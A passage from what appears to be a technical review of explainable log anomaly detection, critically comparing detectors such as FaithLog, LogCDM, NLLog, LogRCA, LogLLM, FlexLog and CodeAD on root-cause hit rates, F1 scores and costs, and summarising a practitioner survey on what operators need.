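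Even a faithful list of messages can be hard to interpret. In one of NLLog's HDFS examples, the message that a block "is added to invalid set" occurs three times in a normal session and counts slightly against an anomaly, with a score of −0.07. In an anomalous session, the same message occurs four times and is the strongest evidence for an anomaly, with a score of +2.12. The message is routine, so the difference must come from the extra copy or the surrounding messages, and a ranked list doesn't show the operator which. *LogSemFuse* criticizes SHAP and a similar method, LIME, more generally for assigning importance to a model's inputs without explaining what the system was doing.

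LIME explains a simple stand-in model fitted around one prediction, and the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that the stand-in may not behave like the original model. The survey also says that the usual removal tests are severely limited as measures of faithfulness for both methods.

### Tests with a known cause

Researchers can avoid disputes over labels by planting the anomaly themselves. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) does this with tabular data. It replaces one value in a row with an extreme one and checks whether an explanation of the PCA detector's score identifies the altered column. In one example, the altered value was in column 8, but the detector's raw error was largest in column 3. Shapley values identified the altered column more often than the raw errors did. A log study could do the same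 by inserting a known message into normal windows, and could then also calculate exactly how often a random guess would find it.

A planted message can test whether an explanation finds an anomaly, but testing whether it finds the cause of a failure requires recorded faults in a running system. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* reports that when its method retrieved ten lines for a failure, they were relevant to the root cause with a probability of 98%. With 50 lines, an average of 60% were relevant, compared with 40% for other methods. The share fell partly because some root causes had fewer than 50 relevant lines. These results are far better than any reported on Thunderbird, but they come from a private industrial system and use a different measure, so the gap can't be credited to the method alone.

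Logs may sometimes not contain enough information to identify the cause. *LEMMA-RCA* provides public data from systems with known faults, including four in an online shop's review service, which ran out of memory, overloaded its processors, filled its storage and was flooded with requests. Methods tested on these data must name the faulty component, not the log line. Using only the logs, none of the five methods tested ranked the right component first for any of the four faults. One of them, BARO, did so for one fault using only performance measurements, such as processor and memory use, and for three using both measurements and logs. Four faults are very few, but the result suggests that an operator may need more than the log to find an alarm's cause, even when the explanation accurately reflects why the detector raised the alarm.

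## Detectors designed to explain their alarms

LogRobust, PLELog, NeuralLog and SwissLog learn only to tell normal windows from anomalous ones, which may explain why their attention often misses the labelled root causes. *Walk the Talk* (He et al.) proposes FaithLog, a detector that also learns where its attention should fall. Other designs build the explanation into the anomaly score, attach it to a conventional classifier, or use a separate program to search for the cause.

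### How FaithLog works

FaithLog starts conventionally. Drain parses the messages, each template becomes a vector that represents its meaning, and a transformer processes the sequence. The first change is in the attention layer. A transformer's attention weights are normally never negative, so they can show that an event matters but not in which direction. FaithLog computes attention along a positive and a negative path and subtracts one from the other:

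A = softmax(Q₊K₊ᵀ/√d)·V₊ − softmax(Q₋K₋ᵀ/√d)·V₋

Q, K and V are three learned versions of the event vectors, and each path has its own set. QKᵀ measures how strongly each pair of events is related, d is the number of entries in each vector in K, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. He and colleagues read a large negative score as a sign that an event is important but unlikely to be the root cause.

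A second component, the locator, gives each event e a root-cause score L(e). Training then minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | −Σ [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] | Correct verdicts on whole windows |
| Ranking | max(0, 1 + highest L in a normal window − highest L in an anomalous window) | A top score at least 1 higher in anomalous windows than in normal ones |
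| Alignment | Σ L(e) log(L(e)/A(e)) | Attention that matches the locator's scores |
| Removal | 1 + p′ − p | Confidence that falls when the top event disappears |

Here y is a window's label, ŷ is the predicted probability of an anomaly, and p and p′ are the detector's confidence before and after the event with the most attention is removed from its input.

If the highest score is 0.8 in a normal window and 1.2 in an anomalous one, the ranking loss is 1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. Training then lowers the first score and raises the second until the second is at least 1 higher. This requires no labels for individual events, which is FaithLog's main practical advantage.

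Because p and p′ lie between 0 and 1, the removal loss reaches zero only if confidence falls from 1 to 0. This pushes the detector towards decisions that depend on a single event. In a long burst of one error, a good detector should remain confident after one copy is removed, but the loss penalises it for doing so.

The published formulas are also incomplete. As printed, A gives each event a list of numbers that can be negative, but the alignment loss needs one positive number per event. He and colleagues must convert one into the other, but they don't explain how. They also don't say whether the removal loss applies to normal windows. If it does, and p is the probability of an anomaly, the loss is lower when p is higher for those windows, which encourages false alarms.

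### FaithLog's results

These are FaithLog's scores in per cent, with the best score among the four older detectors in brackets:

| | HR@1 | HR@5 | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 70.03 (44.32) | 79.42 (73.52) | 88.58 (81.76) |
| Thunderbird | 34.13 (17.36) | 55.86 (53.46) | 82.74 (71.37) |
| System A | 58.41 (52.45) | 81.63 (74.72) | 83.28 (75.73) |

FaithLog scores highest in every comparison, but its margin varies widely. On Thunderbird, the event it ranks first is correct in about one window out of three, which is double the best earlier hit rate. When the top five events are counted, its hit rate there is only 2.4 percentage points higher than NeuralLog's.

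*Walk the Talk* calls this evaluation preliminary. The paper reports no detection accuracy for FaithLog, even though the other three losses compete with the detection loss. A detector could therefore achieve better hit rates while missing more anomalies or raising more false alarms. The paper also doesn't switch the losses off one at a time, so its results can't show which of them helps.

### What the locator learns

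The ranking loss uses only the labels of whole windows, so the locator learns which events distinguish anomalous windows from normal ones, and these may not be the causes. Suppose a network link often drops briefly and recovers, but occasionally stays down and makes jobs fail. The link message then appears in many normal windows, while the job errors appear only in anomalous ones. Training lowers the score of the link message and raises the scores of the job errors, which are symptoms. The alignment loss then moves attention to the job errors too.

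*Walk the Talk* does not compare FaithLog with a simple ranking of the events in each anomalous window by how rarely their templates occur in normal windows. That comparison would show how much FaithLog adds. The ranking might also do well on BGL, where a list of normal templates is nearly enough to detect the anomalies.

The removal loss trains FaithLog on nearly the same quantity that the support rate measures. A high support rate therefore shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the explanations improved.

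### The removal loss in another detector

Wong, Wu and colleagues (2026), a separate research group, came closest to an independent test in *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack*. They trained a detector called LogMILP with and without a similar removal penalty, which they applied only to anomalous windows. Their success rate is a stricter version of the support rate, counting a window only if setting the top event's vector to zero lowers the probability of an anomaly by more than a set margin. Their other measure, Loc@3, is the number of anomalous lines among the top three events, divided by the largest number that could be there.

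| | Success rate, without → with penalty | Loc@3, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.046 → 0.973 | 0.249 → 0.349 |
| Spirit | 0.010 → 0.966 | 0.604 → 0.779 |
| ZooKeeper | 0.013 → 0.996 | 0.872 → 0.892 |

The penalty improved Loc@3 on BGL and Spirit and raised detection F1 on BGL from 0.899 to 0.934. But the success rate rose from almost zero to almost perfect on all three datasets, including ZooKeeper, where the ranking of lines hardly changed. On BGL, about two thirds of the possible hits were still missing from the top three lines.

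For comparison, Wong and colleagues tested LogFormer, a transformer they adapted to score single lines. On Spirit, it had a success rate of 0.94 but a Loc@3 of only 0.19, and its detection AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. A detector can therefore depend heavily on its top event while being wrong about both the event and the window.

The success rates without the penalty also suggest that many of the falls in confidence counted in *Walk the Talk* may have been tiny. Ordinary detectors had support rates between 40% and 82% in that paper, whereas LogMILP without the penalty succeeded in at most 5% of cases when a fall had to exceed a margin to count. The detectors and data differ, so the comparison is not direct.

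### Later systems from FaithLog's group

*United We Stand*, by He and colleagues in the same group, describes Chimera, which uses the same ranking loss but no removal loss. Chimera reports the root cause directly from the locator, and another loss keeps the locator's scores similar to the detector's attention. Its HR@1 is 89.7% on BGL, 68.6% on Thunderbird and 75.3% on System A, well above FaithLog's on all three.

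In this study, Chimera also had higher F1 scores than LogRobust on the same datasets: 0.942, 0.898 and 0.877, against 0.915, 0.841 and 0.843. Training a detector to rank events evidently doesn't have to make it worse at detection, though we can't conclude anything about the removal loss from these scores.

A version of Chimera without the alignment and without the features that its two parts share still had an HR@1 of 55.9% on Thunderbird. If the labels and settings match those in *Walk the Talk*, that is 22 percentage points above FaithLog. FaithLog may lose some of its locator's information when transferring it to attention. However, Chimera's locator is separate from its detector, so its top event may not be what raised the alarm. *United We Stand* gives no support rate, so it tests Chimera's explanations against labels but not against the model.

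Part of FaithLog's lead could also come from how it represents text. *Bifrost* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) kept LogRCA as the root-cause method and changed only the language model that turns messages into vectors. HR@1 on BGL was 40.0% with GloVe (a dictionary of word vectors), 58.6% with BERT (an early transformer) and 90.1% with the paper's own model. This 50-point range is almost twice FaithLog's lead on BGL, and *Walk the Talk* doesn't say whether the older detectors received the same vectors as FaithLog.

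The Bifrost model is trained partly on normal messages with fault phrases inserted, and it learns to place these altered messages far from the originals. A program collects the phrases by searching for text similar to "warning", "error" and "fatal". This training helps a lot on BGL, which suggests that most of the labelled root causes there are worded like faults. It would help much less with a cause that reads like routine work, such as a harmless-looking configuration change.

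The same paper leaves Hadoop out of the root-cause test because Hadoop lacks root-cause labels. Hadoop has labels only for whole runs, while BGL and Thunderbird have alert tags on single lines. The root-cause labels may therefore come from the alert tags after all, despite the low hit rates on BGL in *Walk the Talk*.

### LogCDM: a score that splits into transitions

LogCDM, the compact detector from November 2026, includes a score that one can take apart without a separate explanation method. It counts how often each message follows another and compares those frequencies with normal logs. If π(u) is the share of transitions in the window that start from message u, P(v|u) the share of those that lead to v, and R(v|u) the same share in normal logs, the drift score is

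s² = Σ π(u) · (P(v|u) − R(v|u))² / R(v|u)

with the sum over all pairs of messages u and v. Each pair contributes one term, so the terms can be ranked and always add up to the score. All transitions that never occurred in normal logs share a small reference value of 0.001, which keeps the score finite.

Such a score can detect a change that a forecasting detector would miss. Suppose a message normally follows u 1% of the time but now follows it every time. DeepLog raises no alarm if that message is among its accepted predictions, whereas LogCDM's drift score rises by 99 times π(u). The score can also show that a transition has become too rare, which attention cannot do. But a missing transition adds at most π(u) to the score, so it will usually rank far below the transition that replaced it.

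Talukdar and colleagues illustrate the method with one anomalous BGL window, in which five transitions account for 74% of the drift score:

| Transition | Share in this window, P | Share in normal logs, R | Part of drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error → same error | 0.55 | 0.005 | 30% |
| Normal message → error | 0.30 | 0.005 | 17.5% |
| Error → recovery message | 0.20 | 0.03 | 12.5% |
| Routine message → routine message | 0.125 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
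| Transitions never seen in normal logs | 0.10 | 0.001 | 6.5% |

The numbers in this example do not fit the formula, although it looks like a useful description of a burst of errors. Before weighting by π(u), the first row's term is about 62 times the third row's, yet its part of the score is only 2.4 times as large. The error in the third row would therefore have to occur about 26 times as often as the one in the first, and the routine message in the fourth row about 63 times as often. The repeating error in the first row would then make up at most about 1% of the window, or one line in 100, and a single line can't follow itself. The example is best read as an illustration of the output format.

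Even if the numbers were correct, the 74% would apply only to the drift score, one of three that LogCDM combines to raise an alarm. The other two measure how surprising the sequence is and how far the window's graph of transitions lies from a normal graph. On BGL, the learned weights are 1.75 for drift, 1.50 for surprise and 2.75 for the graph. Removing both the drift and graph scores lowers F1 only from 0.870 to 0.845, so the surprise score alone could trigger many of the alarms. Talukdar and colleagues write that every alarm comes with the transitions that caused it, which is true of the drift score but not of the combined score.

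This example is the only evidence for the explanations. The only outside check is that the transitions agree with the window's alert category, which indicates a kernel problem. No test compares the transitions with known causes or measures whether removing the transitions would stop the alarm.

### NLLog: sentences an operator can read

*NLLog* addresses a different problem, that an operator may not understand the highlighted message. Its rules rewrite each template as a sentence stating which component acted, what it did and how severe the event was. For example, the BGL message "RAS KERNEL FATAL rts panic! – stopping execution" becomes "Kernel runtime system encountered a panic and halted execution (fatal)." The same template always produces the same sentence, so an operator can check the rules once and needn't worry about a language model inventing details.

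The rewriting takes more manual work on some systems than on others. On HDFS, 36 of 44 templates needed their own wording rules, and F1 fell from 0.998 to 0.695 when NLLog used a generic sentence frame instead. On BGL, the generic frame made almost no difference. The rules affect the detector's input as well as its explanations, so poor wording can cause missed anomalies or false alarms.

Clearer wording also does not add a diagnosis. An operator reading the panic sentence learns that the kernel stopped but not why. Because NLLog replaces addresses and block identifiers with placeholders, the operator has to check the raw log to find out which machine was involved.

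NLLog has better evidence than LogCDM that its explanations reflect the detector's decisions, because it includes the removal and insertion tests described earlier. It also tests the effect of an attacker hiding an anomaly by padding the log with harmless messages. With 50% padding, at least one tagged line still appeared among the top 15 in 90% of the BGL windows tested, compared with 100% without padding. On HDFS, the detector's recall fell from 100% to 93.5%.

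None of these tests uses known causes. *NLLog* also includes no controlled study with analysts, so it does not show whether the sentences help them or save them time.

### LogRCA: starting from the failure

LogRCA ranks the log lines written shortly before a known failure, but does not explain an alarm. The time of the failure can come from a monitoring system or a specific log message, and someone has to choose how far back to look. *LogRCA* uses three seconds in its test on Android devices, where a window contains between 305 and 11,209 lines.

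For training, LogRCA treats every line outside these windows as normal and every line inside them as unknown. A transformer gives each line a score z, which is the length of its output vector. The loss is z² for a normal line and q²/z for an unknown one, where q is the share of all lines that are normal. The first term pushes scores down and the second pushes them up. If a type of line occurs a times outside the windows and b times inside, and the network can score it freely, the total loss is lowest at

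z = ∛(q²b / 2a)

In the Android data, about 300,000 lines fall inside the windows and 44 million outside. A routine line spread evenly over the log would score about 0.15, while a line that occurs as many times inside the windows as outside would score about 0.79. LogRCA also gives rare kinds of failure more weight, which changes these values. The score therefore measures how strongly a line is associated with the moments before failures, and an early symptom can score as high as the cause. The short window excludes symptoms that appear after the failure, but it would also exclude a possible cause such as a network link that broke ten minutes earlier.

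A strength of LogRCA's evidence is that industry experts labelled the root-cause lines for 80 real failures, with 3 to 50 lines each. When LogRCA returned ten lines, its average score was 93.5%, compared with 36.1% for a simpler neural network. The paper calls this score recall but describes it as the share of returned lines that belong to the root cause, which is precision. A high score therefore doesn't show that LogRCA found the whole root cause, since ten lines cannot contain most of a 50-line explanation. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because all ten lines were relevant in 75 of the 80 cases, which would give an average of 93.75% even if the other five scored zero.

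With 50 lines, LogRCA found every labelled line in 65 of the 80 cases, and the simpler network did so in 57. LogRCA's main advantage is therefore that it puts the relevant lines first, which saves reading time.

Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are private. Most log-based root-cause studies use internal data and labels from in-house experts, according to the review *AI for IT Operations (AIOps) on Cloud Platforms* (2023). When *United We Stand* retested LogRCA on public data, LogRCA ranked a root cause first in 42.9% of BGL windows and about half that share of Thunderbird windows. Those windows had only 20 events and no recorded failure times, so the low scores do not refute the Android result. Still, they suggest that an operator should test LogRCA on a few past failures with known causes before relying on its first ten lines.

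## Large language models as log anomaly detectors

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. That text includes manuals, source code and error messages, so an LLM can treat "Connection refused" as a sign of trouble without any labelled logs from the system it monitors. This helps with earlier detectors' need for labels and difficulty with unfamiliar wording, but operators may get verdicts that change from run to run, explanations they can't check, and a charge for every window. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers on language models and logs, about two thirds of them on anomaly detection or parsing.

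### Four ways to use a language model

Prompting leaves the model unchanged. The operator sends it the log messages from a window as text, with an instruction to label them normal or anomalous. A zero-shot prompt contains no examples, while a few-shot prompt includes a few labelled windows.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled logs. *LogLLM* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) combines two language models, BERT and Llama 3, and fine-tunes them. It uses hand-written text patterns instead of a parser to replace addresses, file paths and other variable parts. BERT turns each message into one vector, and a small linear layer converts the vector into the form Llama takes as input. Llama then receives the sequence of vectors and a question about whether the sequence is normal or anomalous. Using one vector per message instead of one per word lets long windows fit in memory.

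LogLLM is trained in three stages. Llama first learns to answer with one of two fixed sentences, then BERT and the linear layer learn to produce vectors that Llama can use, and finally all the parts train together. Guan and colleagues also repeat examples of the rarer class until they make up a chosen share of the training data. If 3% of sessions were anomalous and the target was 30%, each anomaly would appear about 14 times. On four public datasets, LogLLM's F1 was on average 6.6% higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Because LogLLM always answers with one of the same two sentences, operators get no more information than a label would give them.

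FlexLog, the detector in *LLM meets ML*, averages the predictions of a fine-tuned LLM (Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters), a decision tree, k-nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Hadadi (2025), in *Automated Log Analysis*, explains that the LLM is combined with other models because LLMs generalise from little data but struggle to capture structured patterns in logs. FlexLog also stores its results and reuses them when a log sequence recurs.

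*CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to write detection rules, which then run on new logs without the LLM. CodeAD gives the model five normal and five anomalous log windows that resemble each other, and the model writes a Python function to tell them apart. CodeAD runs the function on those ten windows, sends any errors back to the model for repair, and then tests the function on other training windows. A function that checks for one particular address would fail this last test, and the model would have to rewrite it more generally. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.

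### One window, two kinds of detector

Suppose a 20-line window from Thunderbird has 19 routine lines and this made-up one, in which IB stands for InfiniBand, the network between the machines:

```
[KERNEL_IB] path query failed, return code = -254
```

A prompted model might label the window anomalous and generate the explanation that the network could not find a route, probably because of a faulty cable. An operator can understand this at once, but no log line mentions a cable, and nothing shows whether the error code, the word "failed" or something in the other 19 lines led to the label.

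Huang and colleagues print a rule that CodeAD generated for Thunderbird. In simplified form, it raises an alarm if either condition holds:

```
any line starts with [KERNEL_IB] and contains "failed, return code = -254"
at least 10 lines contain "Connection refused" or "Inappropriate ioctl for device"
```

The window meets the first condition, and an operator can check much more than with the prompted model:

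| Question | Prompted model | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which line set off the alarm? | The reason may cite one, but others may have mattered | The line that matches the pattern |
| Where is the threshold? | Hidden | Ten matching lines |
| Would the alarm stop without that line? | Ask again, perhaps several times | Yes, unless another condition holds |
| How can the operator stop a false alarm? | Reword the prompt and retest other windows | Edit the condition |

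The paper describes the second condition as more than ten errors, but in the code ten are enough. An operator can catch that kind of mistake in code. Neither detector identifies the cause of return code -254.

A missed anomaly is harder to inspect than an alarm. CodeAD runs its normal rules first, and a match with any of them ends the check. For Thunderbird, it has 80 normal rules totaling about 4,300 lines of code and six anomaly rules totaling 84 lines. CodeAD also labels a window normal if it matches no rule, so it can miss new kinds of fault. DeepLog has the opposite weakness, since it flags every new message.

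### Prompted models against trained ones

Patel (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection*, compared 12 configurations in April 2026. The "context" prompts add a description of the system, timing statistics, words that signal trouble and instructions on the answer's format. These are the F1 scores:

| | HDFS | BGL | Thunderbird | Spirit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, logistic regression | 0.932 | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.831 |
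| Drain, random forest | 0.951 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.864 |
| Spell, SVM | 0.928 | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.827 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.978 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.932 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 0.989 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.883 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.812 |
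| GPT-4, five examples | 0.917 | 0.893 | 0.872 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4, context | 0.912 | 0.887 | 0.864 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4, context and five examples | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.879 |

The fine-tuned models perform best on every dataset. GPT-4 without labelled examples comes close to the parser-based methods, so it would be useful to an operator who has no labels.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Patel does not state how the data was split. On the supercomputer logs, each 20-line window starts one line after the previous one, so neighbouring windows share 19 lines. If Patel shuffled the windows before splitting them, test lines would leak into the training set, which would help the trained models but not a zero-shot prompt.

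Patel credits the context prompt with an improvement of 8–12%, but the table shows a gain of about three points. The context includes a list of words such as "error" and "fatal", which is a strong hint when people labelled the data by its wording. GPT-4 with context also scored lower on HDFS when given 1% of the labels as examples (0.891) than when given none (0.912), which seems wrong.

The methods also failed in different ways on HDFS. Unusual sequences of normal messages accounted for 45% of the parser-based methods' errors, and new templates for another 32%. The fine-tuned models handled new templates, but 68% of their errors came from sequences too long to fit in their input. The prompted models gave inconsistent answers and had trouble with abnormal numbers, such as unusual memory values.

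Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, kept the logs in time order and found a much wider gap in F1:

| | BGL | HDFS | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 0.609 | 0.642 | 0.476 |
| Few-shot prompt | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.449 |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | 0.653 | 0.649 | 0.526 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| Llama2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.982 |

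The prompted models may score no better than a detector that flags every sequence. Every reported recall on BGL and HDFS is a multiple of 1/3,000, which suggests that each test set had exactly 3,000 anomalous sequences, probably a sample. If each also had 3,000 normal sequences, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667.

Li and colleagues don't name the prompted model, but its size score matches Llama2-7B's. Model size can't fully explain the low scores, because Patel's Llama-3-8B is about the same size and did far better. Neither study shows what current models can do, because GPT-4 is several generations old and even GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models.

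Fine-tuning seems to help with noisy data too. Llama2-7B kept a high F1 when Li and colleagues added errors to the log structure, the wording or the labels at rates of up to 25%. LogRobust did far worse with wrong labels in Le and Zhang's test. If Li and colleagues also trained on a balanced sample, that could explain part of the difference.

### FlexLog on changing logs

*LLM meets ML* tests FlexLog on logs that changed after training, and removes every test sequence that also occurs in the training data. LightAD, the closest competitor, picks the best of FlexLog's three small models for each dataset. These are the F1 scores:

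| Change after training | FlexLog | LightAD | CNN | LogRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop 2 to Hadoop 3 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.927 |
| Spark 2 to Spark 3 | 0.892 | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.757 |
| New attack types (ADFA) | 0.704 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.494 |
| Altered HDFS sequences | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.942 | 0.760 |
| Altered Spark templates | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.899 | 0.941 |

FlexLog's clearest gain was on Spark 3, where it raised almost no false alarms but missed about one anomaly in five. Its leads over LightAD on ADFA and HDFS were not statistically significant.

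FlexLog achieved this with 22% to 37% of the distinct training sequences that the other detectors used. But on every dataset except ADFA, its training set included all the distinct anomalous sequences and left out only normal ones. An operator would have to find those anomalies first, so FlexLog reduces labelling work by less than these figures suggest. The ADFA results are better evidence because the training sequences were a random sample. With 500 training sequences, FlexLog's F1 was 13 percentage points higher than LightAD's, but with 50, every detector's F1 was below 0.60.

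### CodeAD on BGL, Hadoop and Thunderbird

Huang and colleagues used 20-line windows, with 60% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing. Each cell gives F1, with precision and recall in brackets:

| | BGL | Hadoop | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAD, GPT-5-mini | 0.926 (0.962, 0.894) | 0.973 (1.000, 0.947) | 0.870 (0.993, 0.775) |
| CodeAD, GPT-5 | 0.948 (0.990, 0.909) | 0.965 (1.000, 0.932) | 0.821 (0.969, 0.712) |
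| AdaptiveLog | 0.925 (0.923, 0.927) | 0.919 (0.922, 0.917) | 0.818 (0.819, 0.817) |
| LogRobust | 0.907 (0.897, 0.917) | 0.615 (0.456, 0.944) | 0.726 (0.654, 0.817) |

AdaptiveLog combines a small language model with a large one. CodeAD raises few false alarms, but with GPT-5-mini it missed more than a fifth of the anomalous Thunderbird windows. (Another table in the paper prints 97.7% for GPT-5 on BGL, which doesn't fit the published precision and recall.)

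The Hadoop result is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues do not explain how they labelled the windows. They must have done something other than apply Hadoop's run-level labels directly, since those mark most runs as anomalous. One of the baselines caught every anomalous window with a precision of 9.8%, so at most 9.8% of the windows can have been labelled anomalous.

On Hadoop, all the conditions in CodeAD's anomaly rules are keyword matches. Automating such rules would save an operator work, but the Hadoop result is little evidence of how well CodeAD detects faults that no keyword identifies. CodeAD also needs labelled examples of both normal and anomalous logs. Its F1 on Thunderbird fell from 0.870 to 0.356 when it had no windows of the opposite class to compare.

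### Whether the models had already seen the test data

If a model's training text includes the test data, the model may score well by recalling that data rather than by detecting anomalies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on LLMs, calls this data contamination. According to *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026), HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird are the most widely used test sets for LLM-based log detectors, and all three have been public for years. BGL and Thunderbird, the two supercomputer logs, are a particular risk because their original files include the labels alongside the messages, so a model trained on those files would have seen both.

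No known study measures contamination on log datasets, so it remains plausible but unproven. A simple check would be to give a model the first half of some BGL lines and see whether it reproduces the exact node names and timestamps that follow. Testing on private logs written after the model's training would be more convincing. Contamination could also affect fine-tuned detectors, because they start from models already trained on large amounts of public text.

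### Whether the answers repeat

Patel reports that the same sequence can get different verdicts in different runs, and attributes this to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. But the tests used a temperature of zero, which should remove most of the randomness. Neither Patel nor Li and colleagues report how often a model changes its verdict when it is given the same window again.

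*LLM meets ML* also warns that answers vary even after fine-tuning. If Mistral's answer contains no valid label, FlexLog queries it up to five more times, raising the temperature each time. If that fails, FlexLog labels the sequence normal to avoid a false alarm, which can cause it to miss an anomaly. Storing verdicts gives repeated sequences the same label, even when that label is wrong.

The prompt can change a detector's behaviour even when F1 changes little. In Li and colleagues' BGL test, adding a few examples to the prompt raised recall from 0.499 to 0.865 and lowered precision from 0.781 to 0.547. F1 rose by only 0.06, but an operator who had been missing half the anomalies would now have received almost as many false alarms as correct ones.

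Once written, CodeAD's rules always produce the same result for the same logs, but their quality depends on the model that writes them. With DeepSeek-R1, F1 was 0.958 on BGL but only 0.476 on Thunderbird.

### Whether the written reason matches the verdict

Ma and colleagues warn that explanations from LLMs can appear coherent when the logs only weakly support them. If a model gives its label before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the label. Reasoning written before the label can influence it, but the label may still depend on something the written reasoning leaves out.

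The removal tests used on attention scores would also work on the log line cited in a model's reason, but a researcher would have to ask the model several times because its answers can vary. Patel and Li et al. score only the labels, so their results don't measure the quality of the reasons.

### What it costs to read every window

At Alibaba's upper rate of 200 million lines an hour, each hour of logs would fill 10 million windows of 20 lines. The table estimates what each method would need to keep up with that rate. The estimates use Patel's figures and, for CodeAD, Huang and colleagues' running time on Thunderbird. The measurements were made on different hardware, and the prices exclude the cost of the operator's own computers.

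| | Time per window | Windows in progress at once | Provider's charge per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, random forest | 0.3 ms | 1 | none |
| CodeAD's rules | 3.8 ms | 11 | none |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 12.4 ms | 34 | none |
| Llama-3-8B, run locally | 156 ms | 433 | none |
| GPT-3.5, context | 340 ms | 944 | $8,200 |
| GPT-4, context | 890 ms | 2,472 | $84,000 |

FlexLog takes 0.77 to 0.99 seconds per sequence, about as long as GPT-4. Writing CodeAD's rules costs about $4 per dataset with GPT-5-mini and $39 with GPT-5, but operators pay this only when they create or update the rules.

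Huang and colleagues cite a similar estimate of $60,000 for an hour of logs with GPT-4, assuming ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per line. Newer models can be much cheaper. They paid about $0.95 per million tokens for GPT-5-mini. At that rate, the same hour would cost about $1,900, which is still almost $17 million a year.

Privacy concerns also limit the use of outside providers, because logs can reveal user identifiers and the layout of internal networks. Ma and colleagues note that this leads many designers to prefer models that operators run themselves, which means buying enough hardware to process log entries as they arrive.

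They consider a mixed design the most practical compromise, with small models handling routine windows and an LLM checking only the uncertain ones. If the small models forwarded 1% of windows to the LLM, the GPT-4 cost in the table would fall to $840 an hour. The LLM could then dismiss some of their false alarms, but it could not recover an anomaly they had discarded.

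## What operators need and what deployments have shown

In *Practitioners' Expectations on Log Anomaly Detection*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people who run systems what they want from a detector. They interviewed 15 professionals at eight companies, including Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, and used the answers to write a questionnaire that 312 people in 36 countries completed.

### What practitioners ask for

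Nearly all respondents (95.5%) called an automated log anomaly detector essential or worthwhile. They were told to assume that the tool would meet their expectations, so the figure reflects demand for a good detector. Among the 174 who already used log monitoring tools to find anomalies, 48.2% were dissatisfied and 19.3% were satisfied. Most of these tools search for keywords and only about a quarter use machine learning, so this dissatisfaction is weak evidence about neural detectors.

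| Requirement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Recall above 60% | 70.2% |
| Recall above 80% | 39.1% |
| Precision above 60% | 74.0% |
| Precision above 80% | 42.3% |
| Alarm within 5 seconds | 51.3% |
| Alarm within 1 second | 38.8% |
| A reason for each alarm | 84.5% |
| Works on logs with different structures | 83.8% |
| Adjustable, for example in its thresholds | 78.2% |
| Security and privacy measures | 66.6% |

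These are minimum demands, so a detector with a recall of 70% would satisfy the 60.9% of respondents who don't insist on more than 80%. LogRobust's precision of 0.318 on the Thunderbird test with 27 anomalies would be too low for about three quarters of respondents. The demand for speed also rules out long windows, because a detector that waits for a full hour of logs before judging them can't raise an alarm within five seconds. Most respondents (58.3%) also wanted the tool to remove or anonymise sensitive information, which matters most if the logs go to an outside language-model provider.

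The sample has clear weaknesses. Ma and colleagues emailed 9,933 contributors to open-source projects and got 236 usable answers, a rate of 2.4%. They recruited the other 76 respondents through their own professional contacts. People who care about log analysis were probably more likely to reply, and only 29% of respondents work mainly in operations and maintenance.

He and colleagues base their idea of diagnostic faithfulness on a survey of cloud engineers, but they don't report the number of participants, the questions or the answers. The larger survey supports their premise that engineers want explanations, though we can't tell whether the engineers at the cloud provider would accept attention scores as explanations.

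### How far published detectors meet these needs

Ma and colleagues compared the answers with 36 papers from 2014 to 2024 that each propose a detector. Thirty papers report a recall of at least 80%, and 26 report a precision that high. However, 23 give no detection time, only four test a detector on a system it wasn't trained on, and none offers customisation or privacy protection. Only one describes a detector that produces an explanatory report, and that paper includes no test of whether the report helps anyone.

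Ma and colleagues conclude that most of the detectors are accurate enough for every respondent. That is too generous, since most of the papers test on HDFS and BGL, where very simple methods also score well. About half of the respondents did not want to prioritise detectors described as having over 80% precision and recall on public data. In their comments, 26 people mentioned the lack of explanations, 19 doubted that the detectors could handle other logs, and 12 worried about ease of use.

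Labelled anomalous logs were always available to 43.5% of respondents and sometimes available to another 40.2%. If those labels are usable, supervised detectors would be practical for more operators than researchers tend to assume. But "available" could mean a handful of old incident tickets, and the answers don't show how many labels respondents had or how accurate the labels were.

### Scores on logs from industry

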